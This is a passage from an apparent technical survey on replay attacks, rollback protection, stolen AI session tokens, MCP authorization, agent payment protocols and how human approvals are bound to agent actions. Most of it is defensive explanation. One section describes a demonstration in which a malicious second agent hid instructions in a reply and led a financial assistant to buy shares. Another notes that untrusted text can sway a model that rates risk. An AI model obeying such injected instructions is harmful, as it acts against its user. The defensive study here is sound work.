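The key maker NXP agreed that the vulnerability was real but said it was in the receivers, which other companies make. Omron, another key maker, didn't reply. Members of the car industry's security group acknowledged the finding. Csikor and colleagues report no fix from any manufacturer, and note that a car that can't receive software updates over the air would have to go back to a dealer or factory. They suggest adding a timestamp to each code, as some newer key systems can, and keeping separate counters for locking and unlocking, so that old lock codes couldn't reset the unlocking counter. Car-sharing companies could also switch off the key receiver until a customer has unlocked the car through the app.

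### When the verifier's own memory goes back

The car's counter went backwards because of messages it received. A computer's memory can also go backwards when someone replaces its saved data with an older copy, which is called a *rollback*. *Memoir*, a 2011 system by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, distinguishes this from an ordinary replay, in which a recipient with an up-to-date memory gets an old message. After a rollback, the recipient's own memory is old, so it cannot recognise anything it received after that copy was saved.

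A *protected module* is a small program that special hardware or software isolates from the rest of a computer. Such a module might check passwords and allow only ten wrong guesses. It has to save its count of guesses somewhere, usually on the computer's ordinary disk, encrypted and with a checksum. Someone who controls the disk can't read or alter the saved state, but they can keep the copy from before the first guess and put it back after the ninth. The copy is genuine, so the checksum is correct, and the module allows another ten guesses.

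A counter in a tamper-resistant hardware module can prevent rollback, but it can also lock the owner out after an ordinary crash. The module raises the counter with each new state, writes the value into that state, and rejects any saved state with a different value. Suppose the counter and the latest state on disk are both at 41. The module handles a request and raises the counter to 42, but the power fails before the new state reaches the disk. The newest saved state is still at 41, so the module will always reject it.

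Letting the computer go back one step after a crash would restore lost synchronization, but anyone can cause a crash by pulling the plug. An attacker could guess a password, cut the power, and return to the state before the guess to try again.

Memoir allows the step back only if the computer repeats exactly the same request. In place of a simple count, the protected hardware stores a summary of all the requests so far:

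new summary = Hash(old summary, latest request)

A hash function turns any data into a short value, and finding other data that gives the same value is infeasible in practice. After the crash in the example, the computer gives the module state 41 and the request that supposedly came next. The module hashes that request together with the summary in state 41. If the result equals the summary in the hardware, the module carries out the request again. Any other request would give a different result, and the module would reject it. So an attacker who crashes the machine after guessing "1234" can only repeat that guess.

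This works because a Memoir module is deterministic. The same state and request always produce the same result, so repeating a request reveals nothing new. The module generates any random numbers it needs from a stored seed. Before each request, the computer saves the current state and the request to disk, and the module then updates the summary before it starts work. If it updated the summary afterwards, an attacker could tell from the delay that a guess was wrong and cut the power before the module recorded it.

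Parno and colleagues built the system and wrote machine-checked proofs of its safety. It added 76 milliseconds to a request. A bigger difficulty was that the protected memory chips of the time tolerated only about 100,000 writes, which a module writing once a second would use up in less than 28 hours. A second version writes only twice each time the computer starts, but it needs a backup power supply to save its summary when the electricity fails.

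Memoir's guarantee covers the module's own state. If the interrupted request had produced an order to another system, repeating the request would produce the same order again, and the other system would have to recognise the duplicate.

*ROTE*, by Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), avoids the slow local memory by having several computers keep track of one another's state. Restoring an old copy on one machine then doesn't work, because the others have a record of the newer state. According to the paper, an attacker would have to reset every participating machine to its initial state. The system was also considerably faster than solutions that rely on memory inside a single machine. However, a computer that restarts while cut off from the group can't check whether its saved state is current, so it has to wait or risk using an outdated one.

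*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens) states that after an interruption, a module in any such system must either recover from its last stored state or stop if it detects tampering. Many systems in use still lack this protection. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides a defence against disk rollback because the protected environments that cloud users now rent don't.

### Rules for recovering safely

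These cases support three rules, but they can't show that any set of rules is sufficient, because they are a small sample of systems that failed or that researchers designed to prevent a known failure.

The recovery procedure should authenticate messages as strongly as normal operation does, including checking that they are fresh. The old car codes, the repeated Wi-Fi message and the challenge that a SIM card answered twice were all genuine, so verifying a checksum or code could not have exposed the problem. The systems needed to check whether the messages were old or repeated. Before an agent's harness accepts a signed approval after a restart, it needs to check that the approval is still unused and still valid, as it would have before the restart.

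Recovery should never move back the record that a verifier uses to refuse old messages. In AKA, the home network may lower its sequence number to match the card's. The card still refuses challenges it has already used, because its own number doesn't change. Memoir loads an earlier state after a crash, but it then requires the same request as before, so the module returns to its pre-crash state. By the same reasoning, restoring an agent's checkpoint shouldn't restore permissions that the agent has used since.

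If the parties can't establish the current state, they should ask for new authorization. Suppose a bank loses its list of used approvals in a crash, and an agent presents the approval to pay Bob $500. The ledger may show whether the payment went through. If it doesn't, the bank should ask the user to confirm the payment again, since treating the approval as unused could pay Bob twice. Confirming again takes the user some time, and it becomes less safe if it happens often. Anthropic's testers missed more of the dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so a system that frequently loses its records can't rely on repeated confirmation to make up for the loss.

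## How are stolen tokens and old messages kept from being used again?

An agent's tokens are usually stored on a computer where other programs may be able to copy them. Many can be used for any number of requests, so a service can't protect itself by refusing a token it has seen before. Instead, services make tokens expire quickly and limit each one to a single service. Some newer designs also require a key that the thief doesn't have.

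### From the user to the outside service

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The agent's software contains an *MCP client*, which reaches each set of tools, such as a calendar or a payment service, through an *MCP server*. MCP's permission system uses parts of OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password.

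Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a local program normally takes its credentials from the user's machine. For servers that the client reaches over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out this path:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens.
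2. The client makes up a secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. It sends along a hash of the secret and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server sends a code back through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an *access token*, and often also for a *refresh token*, with which it can get new access tokens later.
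5. The client includes the access token in every request to the MCP server.
6. If the tool depends on an outside service, such as a bank, the MCP server contacts the bank with a separate token of its own.

Someone who copies the code in step 3 can't redeem it without the secret. The access token in step 5 has no such protection, because it is a bearer token and a copy works as well as the original.

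The same computer often stores two other credentials. When a user logs in to an AI provider's website, the browser stores a *session cookie* so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Developers may also give their agents an *API key*, which works like a long-lasting password for programs.

| What a thief copies | Where the copy would work | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | The AI provider's website | At expiry, or when the provider ends the session |
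| Access token | The MCP server it is meant for, and any server that doesn't check this | Usually at expiry |
| Refresh token | The authorization server, which returns new access tokens | At expiry, replacement or withdrawal |
| The MCP server's own token | The outside service | Usually at expiry |
| API key | The service that issued it | Often only when somebody deletes it |

### Stolen AI sessions in 2026

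*Infostealers* are malicious programs that copy passwords, cookies and keys from a computer and send them to criminals, who sell them in bulk. The identity company Okta searched a batch of this data that a seller had released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 different login tokens for Anthropic accounts on 404 of the machines, and 164 of these tokens hadn't expired by the day of release. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to present it.

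Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens. This depends heavily on Google accounts, which appeared on 4,144 machines, and a Google login covers email and many other services besides AI. Okta doesn't report testing whether the session tokens worked. Some of the unexpired ones may have been useless because the provider had ended the session or because an employer accepted logins only from its own network. A scanning tool found 24 API keys that were still valid, which is firmer evidence. One stolen API key had already cost an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits.

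At the end of August, Anthropic warned some Claude users that common infostealers had copied login sessions from people's computers, and that someone was now picking out the Claude sessions and using up the owners' allowances. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reprints much of the email, which a recipient posted on Reddit. Anthropic had no reason to think that the malware came through Claude. The recipient admitted downloading a pirated game that contained an infostealer, and said two-factor authentication had made no difference. A stolen session bypasses that check because the user has already passed it.

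Anthropic signed the affected users out and removed their saved payment cards. Signing out ended each session everywhere, so the thief's copy stopped working. Signing out doesn't remove the malware, though, which can copy the next session as soon as the user logs in again.

A stolen session can also be used to create new credentials. Citing TechCrunch, eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that Anthropic told one customer, the consultant Grant De Swardt, that somebody had used a compromised session key to create access tokens for Claude Code. De Swardt had seen his usage climb from 45% to 55% after he deliberately stopped his Claude services, but he denied that his computer was compromised. Whichever account is right, ending a session may leave the tokens created from it in place. Anthropic's help page describes logging out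 of all devices and removing Claude Code tokens as separate procedures, so a user should do both after a theft.

How a service checks credentials determines whether it can cancel a stolen one immediately. Okta distinguishes session tokens, which the service looks up in its own records, from signed tokens, which state the holder's permissions. A service that checks only the signature won't detect a cancellation, so a stolen token is limited mainly by the restrictions written into it.

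### Limiting where and how long a token works

**Audience.** In step 2, the client named the MCP server it wanted to use. The authorization server can write that name into the token as its *audience*, and the MCP server then refuses any token that names another server. This resembles the repair to Denning and Sacco's public-key protocol, which added the recipient's name to a signed message that had left it out. The audience check stops a thief from using a token stolen from the calendar server at the payment server, although the token still works at the calendar server. For this check, the MCP server needs only its own name and a way to verify that the token is genuine, not a record of past tokens.

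Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the intended server in their authorization and token requests, and servers to verify that each token was meant for them. The full benefit depends on the authorization server, which may not support audiences, the token values that identify the intended server. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still often omit both steps, though the client's step has been required since June 2025.

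MCP also forbids *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to an outside service instead of getting its own. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The request may be logged under the wrong party at the outside service, which makes a theft harder to investigate. Clients may be able to bypass the MCP server's limits by taking the token straight to the outside service. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

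The same guidance also covers reuse of a user's consent. Some MCP servers connect clients to an outside service and use a single identity there for all of them. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may store a cookie and skip the consent prompt next time, even if the request comes from a client the user hasn't approved. The MCP server must therefore keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the outside service. It must also tie each approval to the response that comes back, using a random value that works once and expires after, for example, ten minutes.

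If an access token expires after ten minutes, a thief has at most ten minutes to use it. The server needs only a clock to enforce this. Most of the signed tokens in Okta's data had lifetimes between a few minutes and an hour. Expiry doesn't stop a thief from using a copy within that time, and reuse isn't suspicious because an agent may send hundreds of requests with one token. Users also won't log in again every ten minutes, so the client needs a refresh token, which lasts longer and is more valuable to a thief.

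With **refresh-token rotation**, the authorization server replaces the refresh token each time the client uses it. MCP requires this for *public clients*, which are programs, such as desktop apps, that can't keep a permanent secret. According to RFC 9700, the 2025 guide to OAuth security best practices, rotation can also reveal a theft.

Suppose the agent holds refresh token R1 and a thief has copied it. The thief uses R1 first and receives R2. When the agent later presents R1, the server detects the reuse. It cannot determine which of the two is the thief, so it cancels R2 and the user has to log in again. If the agent uses R1 first, the thief's attempt triggers the same response. The server has to keep a record linking R1 to its successors for as long as the permission lasts.

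Detection depends on both the user's client and the thief trying to refresh. If the user closes the laptop for a week, the thief can keep refreshing during that time without presenting an old token. An access token the thief already has may also keep working until it expires.

Rotation can also lock out a legitimate client if it loses synchronization with the server, as happened with one-time-password devices. If the server sends the new token, R2, but the connection fails, the agent still has only R1. When the agent tries again with R1, the request looks the same as reuse of a stolen token. To avoid this lockout, some authorization servers accept the old token for a short grace period, but a thief can also use the token during that time.

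### Requiring a key as well as a token

A token needn't be a bearer token. *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP), which RFC 9449 standardised in 2023, ties it to a pair of cryptographic keys that the client generates. The client keeps the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public one. With each request, the client sends the token and a *proof*, a small message it has just signed with the private key. The service that receives them checks these fields:

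| Field in the proof | What the service checks | What the service must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Public key (`jwk`) | The key verifies the signature and matches the token | Nothing |
| Request method and address (`htm`, `htu`) | They match the request that arrived | Nothing |
| Time of signing (`iat`) | It is recent | A reasonably accurate clock |
| Unique identifier (`jti`) | It hasn't appeared before | A list of recent identifiers |
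| Hash of the access token (`ath`) | It matches the token in the request | Nothing |
| Server nonce (`nonce`), if required | The service supplied it recently | Recent nonces, or a way to recognise them |

Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay Bob. A thief who has copied only the token can't sign a proof. If the thief has also copied the proof, the two can be used only for the same kind of request to the same address, and only while the proof is recent. If the bank also keeps the list of identifiers, it will refuse the copied proof once it has received the original.

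Keeping that list is hard for a large service because, as with early data in TLS, it would have to share the list among all the machines that answer at one address. RFC 9449 recognises that this isn't always practical, so a service may rely on a short time limit alone. A copied proof can then be reused until the limit expires.

The server nonce guards against proofs signed in advance. Somebody who controls the client for a few minutes could otherwise sign proofs with future dates and save them for later. A service that requires a nonce refuses the first request and supplies a value that the next proof must contain, so nobody can prepare that proof before receiving the value. Unlike the nonces of 1978, this one doesn't have to be unique to a single request. The service may accept it for several minutes, so it limits the age of a proof without guaranteeing single use.

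DPoP helps against infostealers only if the malware can't copy the private key too. Malware may be able to copy a key stored in an ordinary file, but not one held in protected hardware. Even then, malware that is still running may be able to get the computer to sign requests. The proof also doesn't cover the contents of the request, so the connection or a separate signature must protect Bob's name and the $500.

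For session cookies, Device Bound Session Credentials ties a login to a key on the user's device. Google has added it to Chrome, according to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026). Websites must also support it, and Okta considers adoption to be at an early stage. MCP's core rules still have clients send ordinary bearer tokens and don't require proof of possession.

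### What replaced sessions in MCP

Until July 2026, an MCP server could choose whether to give each client a session identifier (Vaswani, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026). A client that received one had to include it in every later request. The current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, has removed session identifiers (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The motive was mainly practical, since any machine at a large site can now answer any request without access to a shared store of sessions.

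Applications may still need to connect one request to the next. A shopping server, for instance, can return a basket number that the model includes in later calls. The developers prefer this because the model can see the number and pass it from tool to tool. However, the number also appears in the agent's conversation and in any saved copy of it. Under the security guidance, servers must therefore not treat having the number as proof of identity. They should generate it at random, store it under the user's verified identity and reject it if anyone else presents it.

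The new version also changed how a server requests confirmation partway through a task. Suppose an agent asks a server to delete three files. The server replies with a question for the user and a block of data called `requestState`, which records the task's progress. The server then keeps no record of the task itself. The client collects the user's answer and resends the original request with the answer and the block attached, and any of the server's machines can finish the task.

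Since the block passes through the client, someone could alter it or send it twice. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires cryptographic protection against tampering wherever the contents affect permissions. To limit replay, it recommends that the protected part include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. This prevents another user from using the block and prevents anyone from attaching it to a different deletion. According to the specification, these measures don't guarantee single use. Two copies of the same confirmed request, sent a minute apart, would both pass. A server that must act only once has to enforce this itself by keeping the kind of record that the new design otherwise lets it avoid.

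The official Python library adds and verifies tamper protection for developers, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. This is useful because the example in the May release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows a block that is only encoded, so anyone could decode it, change the list of files and encode it again. The example in the final specification uses a protected block.

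Retried requests have also become harder to match to the interrupted originals. Under the old rules, a client that lost its connection could resume the stream of replies. Now the interrupted request is lost, and the client must send it again under a new request number. If the server had already carried out the action, it can't tell from the new number that the second request is a repeat.

When a client uses many authorization servers, an attacker who runs one of them may trick the client into sending the attacker a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, clients must now also record which server they are dealing with and compare it with the name in the response before they send the code anywhere. But servers don't yet have to include their name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check.

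### Expiry and single use in agent payments

Payment protocols for agents have to make the same choices about records. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, lets an agent pay a web service with a signed message. In its original method for dollar-backed digital coins such as USDC, the message contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the times when it becomes valid and expires, and a random nonce. The coin's program on the blockchain records each nonce a payer has used and rejects any second transfer with the same one. All machines on the network use the same record, so an attacker can't take a copy to a server that hasn't seen the original. The record covers only the transfer, so the seller still has to match each payment to one delivery.

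Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from 2025, works with existing payment methods such as cards, so it can't rely on a blockchain to detect repeats. In its first published version, the user's instructions to the agent and the merchant's offer each have an expiry time. The merchant signs the exact contents of the basket and a unique identifier, and the suggested lifetime of this signature is 5 to 15 minutes. The user's authorization contains a nonce and is tied to that basket and payment. Some party to the payment still has to store the identifiers and compare them to recognise a repeat. Each company that adopts AP2 has to implement this check correctly in its own systems, while x402 leaves it to the blockchain.

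### A signed message that OpenClaw could process twice

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people can control through chat apps, had a replay flaw in its support for Nextcloud Talk. Nextcloud Talk notifies OpenClaw of a new message through a *webhook*, a request that one service sends to another when something happens. Each notification contains a random value and a signature covering that value and the message. OpenClaw checked the signature but kept no lasting record of the notifications it had processed. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk webhook replay could trigger duplicate inbound processing* (2026), it could therefore accept an old notification again after a restart, or after its time window for detecting repeats had passed. The agent might then carry out the same instruction twice.

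OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.25. It now keeps a record of received notifications for each account, which survives a restart, and checks it before a message can have any effect. If the owner has specified which Nextcloud server to expect, OpenClaw also verifies that the notification came from there. The signed message already included a random value, but OpenClaw previously had no permanent record of which messages had arrived.

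The advisory rates the flaw as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, and doesn't mention any attacks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, scores it at 6.3. They differ over whether an attacker would need an account or only the right circumstances.

OpenClaw published a related fix on the same day for messages from the telephone service Twilio. OpenClaw did check these messages for repeats, but GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) explains that the check identified each one by a label that the signature didn't cover. Anyone who re-sent a message could change the label, and OpenClaw would treat the copy as new. It now takes the identifier from the authenticated part of the message.

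### Genuine requests that the user doesn't want

A request can pass every check in this section even if the user never wanted it. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security research group Unit 42 in which a financial assistant agent asked a second agent for market news. The malicious second agent hid instructions in its reply, and the assistant bought ten shares. The user saw only a summary of the news. The assistant placed the order itself, so its token would have had the right audience and it could have signed a valid proof of possession. The bank or broker would have had no stolen credential or repeated message to detect.

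Kolhe, who works on agent security at Okta, argues that tokens should record how authority passed from the user through each agent, which ordinary OAuth tokens don't do. Some newer formats let each agent reduce a token's permissions before passing it on, so a news-gathering agent could receive one that can't buy shares. No major identity provider directly supported the two best-known formats when Kolhe wrote in March 2026. These formats wouldn't have prevented the purchase in the demonstration, because the assistant that made it was supposed to be able to trade.

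MCP leaves this problem to server operators. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), which the network-security company Tigera wrote about the release candidate, lists authorization of individual requests and delegation between agents among the matters the specification doesn't cover. An operator can follow all of MCP's token rules and still pay Bob after the user has cancelled, or pay him twice because the agent asked again with a new token.

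## Can an approval be used for something other than what was approved?

An approval can be used for something else if its record leaves out a detail that matters. If the harness saves only that the user allowed a payment, the approval to send Bob $500 also fits a request to send Carol $5,000. Protection against stolen tokens doesn't help, because the request comes from the user's own agent and its token may be new. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they run, therefore separates permission to use a tool from approval of any particular request sent through it. To keep the two separate, a system needs *binding*, which ties an approval to particular details so that it is invalid where those details differ.

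### What an approval can record

For a payment, the payee and the amount matter most. A coding agent's commands depend on more than their wording. A command to delete the folder called "build" may clear out temporary files in one project and remove something valuable in another. An approval can include any of these details:

| Detail | What the approval might also cover without it |
|---|---|
| User | A request the agent makes for somebody else |
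| Agent | The same action by a subagent, a helper that the first agent starts |
| Session | The same action in another conversation, for another task |
| Tool | A different tool with wider powers |
| Full arguments | $5,000 instead of $500, or an extra option at the end of a command |
| Target | Carol's account, or another computer |
| Working directory | The same command in another folder |
| Environment | The same command under different settings |
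| Expiry | The same action next month |

*Arguments* are the values an agent passes to a tool. The *environment* is the settings a command inherits from the system, including the list of folders where the computer looks for programs. If that list changes, the same command can start a different program.

Wang tested a token that covers seven details (person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry). In the tests, including the session and the agent blocked reuse in other sessions and by subagents, though Wang simulated the earlier session.

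A system can check all the details of an action at once by comparing hashes. It writes the approved action in a standard form, with the fields always in the same order, and stores a hash of the result in the approval. When the agent asks to act, the system hashes the new request in the same way. If even one digit of the amount is different, the hashes don't match and the approval doesn't apply. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record that contains such a hash, along with a nonce, the service it is meant for and a validity period. The proposal is one company's draft and hasn't become an internet standard.

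An approval can depend on facts that aren't part of the request. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz for a student. The approval includes a hash of the questions, so nobody can swap them after the teacher has agreed. It also lists two preconditions, that the quiz is still unpublished and that nobody has attempted it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats payments similarly. If a user approves an invoice and the vendor is then blocked, the approval lapses even though the invoice hasn't changed.

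### One-time and standing approvals

A one-time approval can include all of these details because the action is already defined when the user sees it. The user can also approve the action early. In an example from *ZeroGate*, a team finishes a report before its release time, so the file, destination and account are already known. The team can get a short-lived, single-use pass in advance, and needs a new one if the file or destination changes.

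A user who sets a standing "always allow" rule approves later actions before they exist. The harness can only compare each new action with a saved pattern, and the software largely determines how broad that pattern is. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search for pricing data and, tired of prompts, clicks "Always Allow". The saved rule contains only the name of the search tool, so the agent can later search the user's whole home folder without asking. A rule for a file tool can likewise cover both listing and deleting files. Some products let the user limit a rule to one project, but this only controls when the rule is active, so the tool can still reach files outside the project.

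MCP, the protocol many agents use to reach their tools, requires the agent's software to get consent before running a tool, but Li and colleagues point out that the protocol has no way to limit that consent to particular arguments or withdraw it. Each product has to decide how specific an approval can be. The controls in GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, for instance, let an administrator set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny".

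A standing rule can be safer than this. Santos-Grueiro accepts one as valid authorization if the system records its full scope and derives a separate permission from it for each exact action. The user still hasn't seen the later action, but the system can show which limits the user agreed to and whether the action falls within them.

### Seventeen flaws that vendors have fixed

Released products have had security flaws because they applied approvals too broadly. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw and the version that fixes it. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and two concern Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the user gave it. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after a change that should have ended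 it, such as a rewritten script.

Santos-Grueiro set the inclusion rules before reading the advisories. To be included, an advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar rule, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or rule allowed. The review excludes errors in interpreting commands, forged approvals, approvals an agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval. It also excludes four advisories whose meaning was open to dispute. An AI agent separately applied the rules and agreed on 18 of the 21 inclusion decisions, which suggests the rules are fairly clear but leave some room for judgement.

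The fixes fall into five groups:

| What the fix ensures | Cases | Of these, approvals that survived a change |
|---|---|---|
| The approver sees the full command, and that command is what runs | 4 (three OpenClaw, one Cursor) | 0 |
| A standing approval keeps the original arguments, program, folder or machine | 4 (all OpenClaw) | 0 |
| The action runs on the approved machine, in the approved folder or with the approved settings | 3 (two OpenClaw, one Claude Code) | 0 |
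| The approved script, program, folder, plugin or tool-server entry is still the same one | 5 (three OpenClaw, one Cursor, one Claude Code) | 4 |
| The current policy still allows a queued action | 1 (OpenClaw) | 1 |

Some commands start inside another program, called a *wrapper*. When such a command was given "allow always" in OpenClaw, the approval was saved for the wrapper and not for the program inside it, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's allow-always wrapper persistence could bypass future approvals and enable command execution*. Approval of one harmless command could therefore extend to other commands later. Since version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw has saved the approval for the inner program instead.

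Two other OpenClaw flaws involved the text that the approver saw. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records one in which the software identified an approval by the displayed command, which could differ from the command that ran. The approval now has to match the exact arguments of the command that runs. In the other flaw, the displayed text could omit some arguments. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25436*, the fix ties the text to the full list of arguments and rejects a request if the two do not match.

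These flaws weren't necessarily easy to exploit. Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* rates another of the 17 as medium, because the flaw matters only with a particular approval setting and in certain circumstances.

Vendors gave four of the five surviving approvals the standard label for a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. None of the other 12 has this label, so a search for timing flaws alone would have missed them. In seven of the 17, a second check just before the action would not have been enough, because the software had no complete record to compare with the action until the vendor saved more information with the approval or showed more to the approver.

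The sample gives no general failure rate, as Santos-Grueiro also states. It includes only flaws that somebody found and a vendor fixed, with no count of approvals that worked properly. OpenClaw's large share doesn't show that its approvals are worse than the other two products', since researchers may have examined it more closely or its developers may publish more advisories. The problem is also older than AI agents. In 2024 Jenkins, a tool for building software automatically, disclosed that users could rebuild a project after an administrator withdrew approval for its script.

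### How agent frameworks match an approval to an action

Many developers build agents on an existing framework and start with its method of linking a person's decision to the pending action. Santos-Grueiro compared three frameworks, using the versions available in October 2026.

An approval component in LangChain 1.4.4 pauses the agent and collects a decision on each waiting tool call. It matches decisions to calls by position, so the first decision applies to the first call in the list. The OpenHands software development kit (SDK) 1.47.0 runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither framework rereads the approval policy or checks outside services again when the tool runs.

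The OpenAI Agents SDK, version 0.23.1, ties each decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, and looks the decision up when the tool is about to run. If the amount of Bob's payment changed, the fingerprint would change too, and the old approval wouldn't match. This check is the most exact of the three, but it still wouldn't detect that the user had cancelled the payment through another service, because the call and its arguments would be the same.

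Claude Code's documentation describes a second check on where a file path leads when the agent opens the file. This only protects against changes to the path's destination, and only when opening files. Codex's documentation doesn't specify what a one-time approval is tied to, so a developer who needs it to cover only the approved action would have to test Codex or add a check outside it.

### Showing and approving the exact action

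*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a European requirement that an online payment's confirmation code be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. For the same protection, an agent's approval would need to be linked to every argument that affects the result.

Microsoft has adopted a design of this kind for its Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling what agents may do. In the example from Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, an agent pauses before a large transfer until a person responds. Microsoft's architecture decision record ADR 0030 covers how to tie that response to the action. Santos-Grueiro says Microsoft accepted ADR 0030 on 13 September 2026, and Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* defines "accepted" as implemented.

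Under ADR 0030, the approval contains a hash of the action and works only once. The system checks the approval and marks it as used in a single step, so two requests arriving together can't both succeed. The design is *fail-closed*, which means the system refuses the action if it can't complete a check.

A hash ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, but the user also needs an accurate description of that action. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary in the approval window. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a property called *consent integrity*, with four conditions:

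1. A trusted component outside the agent describes the action to the user, based on the action itself and not on the agent's summary.
2. The description includes everything important to security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it deletes something permanently.
3. The description and the user's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't alter or answer.
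4. No other action can run under that consent.

Weng adapted this from a principle for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". Cryptocurrency hardware wallets follow it by showing a transaction on their own screen, so that a compromised computer can't misrepresent it. A payment is easy to display in full, but a computer command may start a long script or a program that nobody can read. Weng therefore accepts a weaker version of the second condition. If the trusted component can't determine what an action does, it has to label the action "uninspectable" and ask the user.

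The prototype, about 500 lines of Python, produces the descriptions and uses a hash to tie each approval to its action. In a small test, it blocked all three attempts to run a different action after approval. The prototype doesn't provide the protected channel or ensure that every action passes through the trusted component. Weng assumes both, and an action that bypassed the component would avoid the hash check.

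Weng also tested the descriptions on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, identifying a specific danger in 405 and marking another 792 as uninspectable. Most of its warnings therefore told the user only that the command couldn't be checked. The other 133 commands passed without a warning, but they weren't equally serious, as 85 wrote to temporary folders and eight did basic things like creating a folder. An earlier version had missed nothing in Weng's own set of examples but failed to catch common kinds of misuse, which is a good reason to prefer results from the independent catalogue.

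Even an accurately described command can have an unexpected effect if something changes before it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* gives several reasons, such as an alias that now stands for a different recipient or a database search that now returns different rows. For example, a user might approve "delete all inactive accounts" after seeing a list of three, but the same command could delete 40 the next day. The paper argues that users should approve the effect, and its software, EffectGuard, simulates risky actions before they run. An approval of the effect would have to include the three accounts as well as the command.

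### Tighter approvals and more frequent prompts

An approval that specifies more details can stop applying in more situations, and each time the user may have to answer another prompt. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after fifty or more prompts, so extra prompts can make users less safe.

Weng tested the prototype on 28,798 examples of normal commands from a public help collection. It asked for approval of 95.9% of them and marked 87.0% as uninspectable, nearly always because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce the prompts, but every misuse that passed without a warning involved trusted tools. The collection covers 6,503 tools and gives rare ones the same weight as common ones, so a typical developer would probably see fewer prompts, though few people would tolerate even half the measured rate.

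Some prompts are unnecessary because the approval depends on details that don't matter to the user. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval was valid for one version of a support ticket, and any edit created a new version. Even an edit to a field the agent hadn't read cancelled the approval, which led to three or four refusals for each of the five models tested. An approval tied only to the relevant fields would avoid this, but somebody has to decide in advance which fields those are.

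Narrower standing rules can also reduce prompts. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that describes each tool call by what it reads, where it sends the result, how sensitive the data is, and what effect the call has. When the agent first searches the sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only. Later searches there need no prompt, but a search of the home folder still does. The user can also set permanent bans that later approvals can't override, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

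On a benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5%. These results can't be compared directly with Weng's because ConLeash can draw on a user's earlier decisions, while Weng's test considered individual commands without them. Li and colleagues also created the benchmark themselves.

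Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and ordinary tool-level prompts. They chose limited standing permissions in ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" for a whole tool in the ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. This suggests that people will use narrower rules if the software offers them. The study is too small to show whether such rules prevent harm over months of use, as saved permissions accumulate.

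For most agents, the evidence favours limited standing rules for routine work and exact, one-time approvals for actions that are hard to undo. Similar guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets agents read data without asking, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and puts financial transactions in a higher category. It also advises against leaving the risk rating to a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent, since that material could cause the model to rate a dangerous request as safe. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists the threshold for asking a person for approval among the field's open questions.

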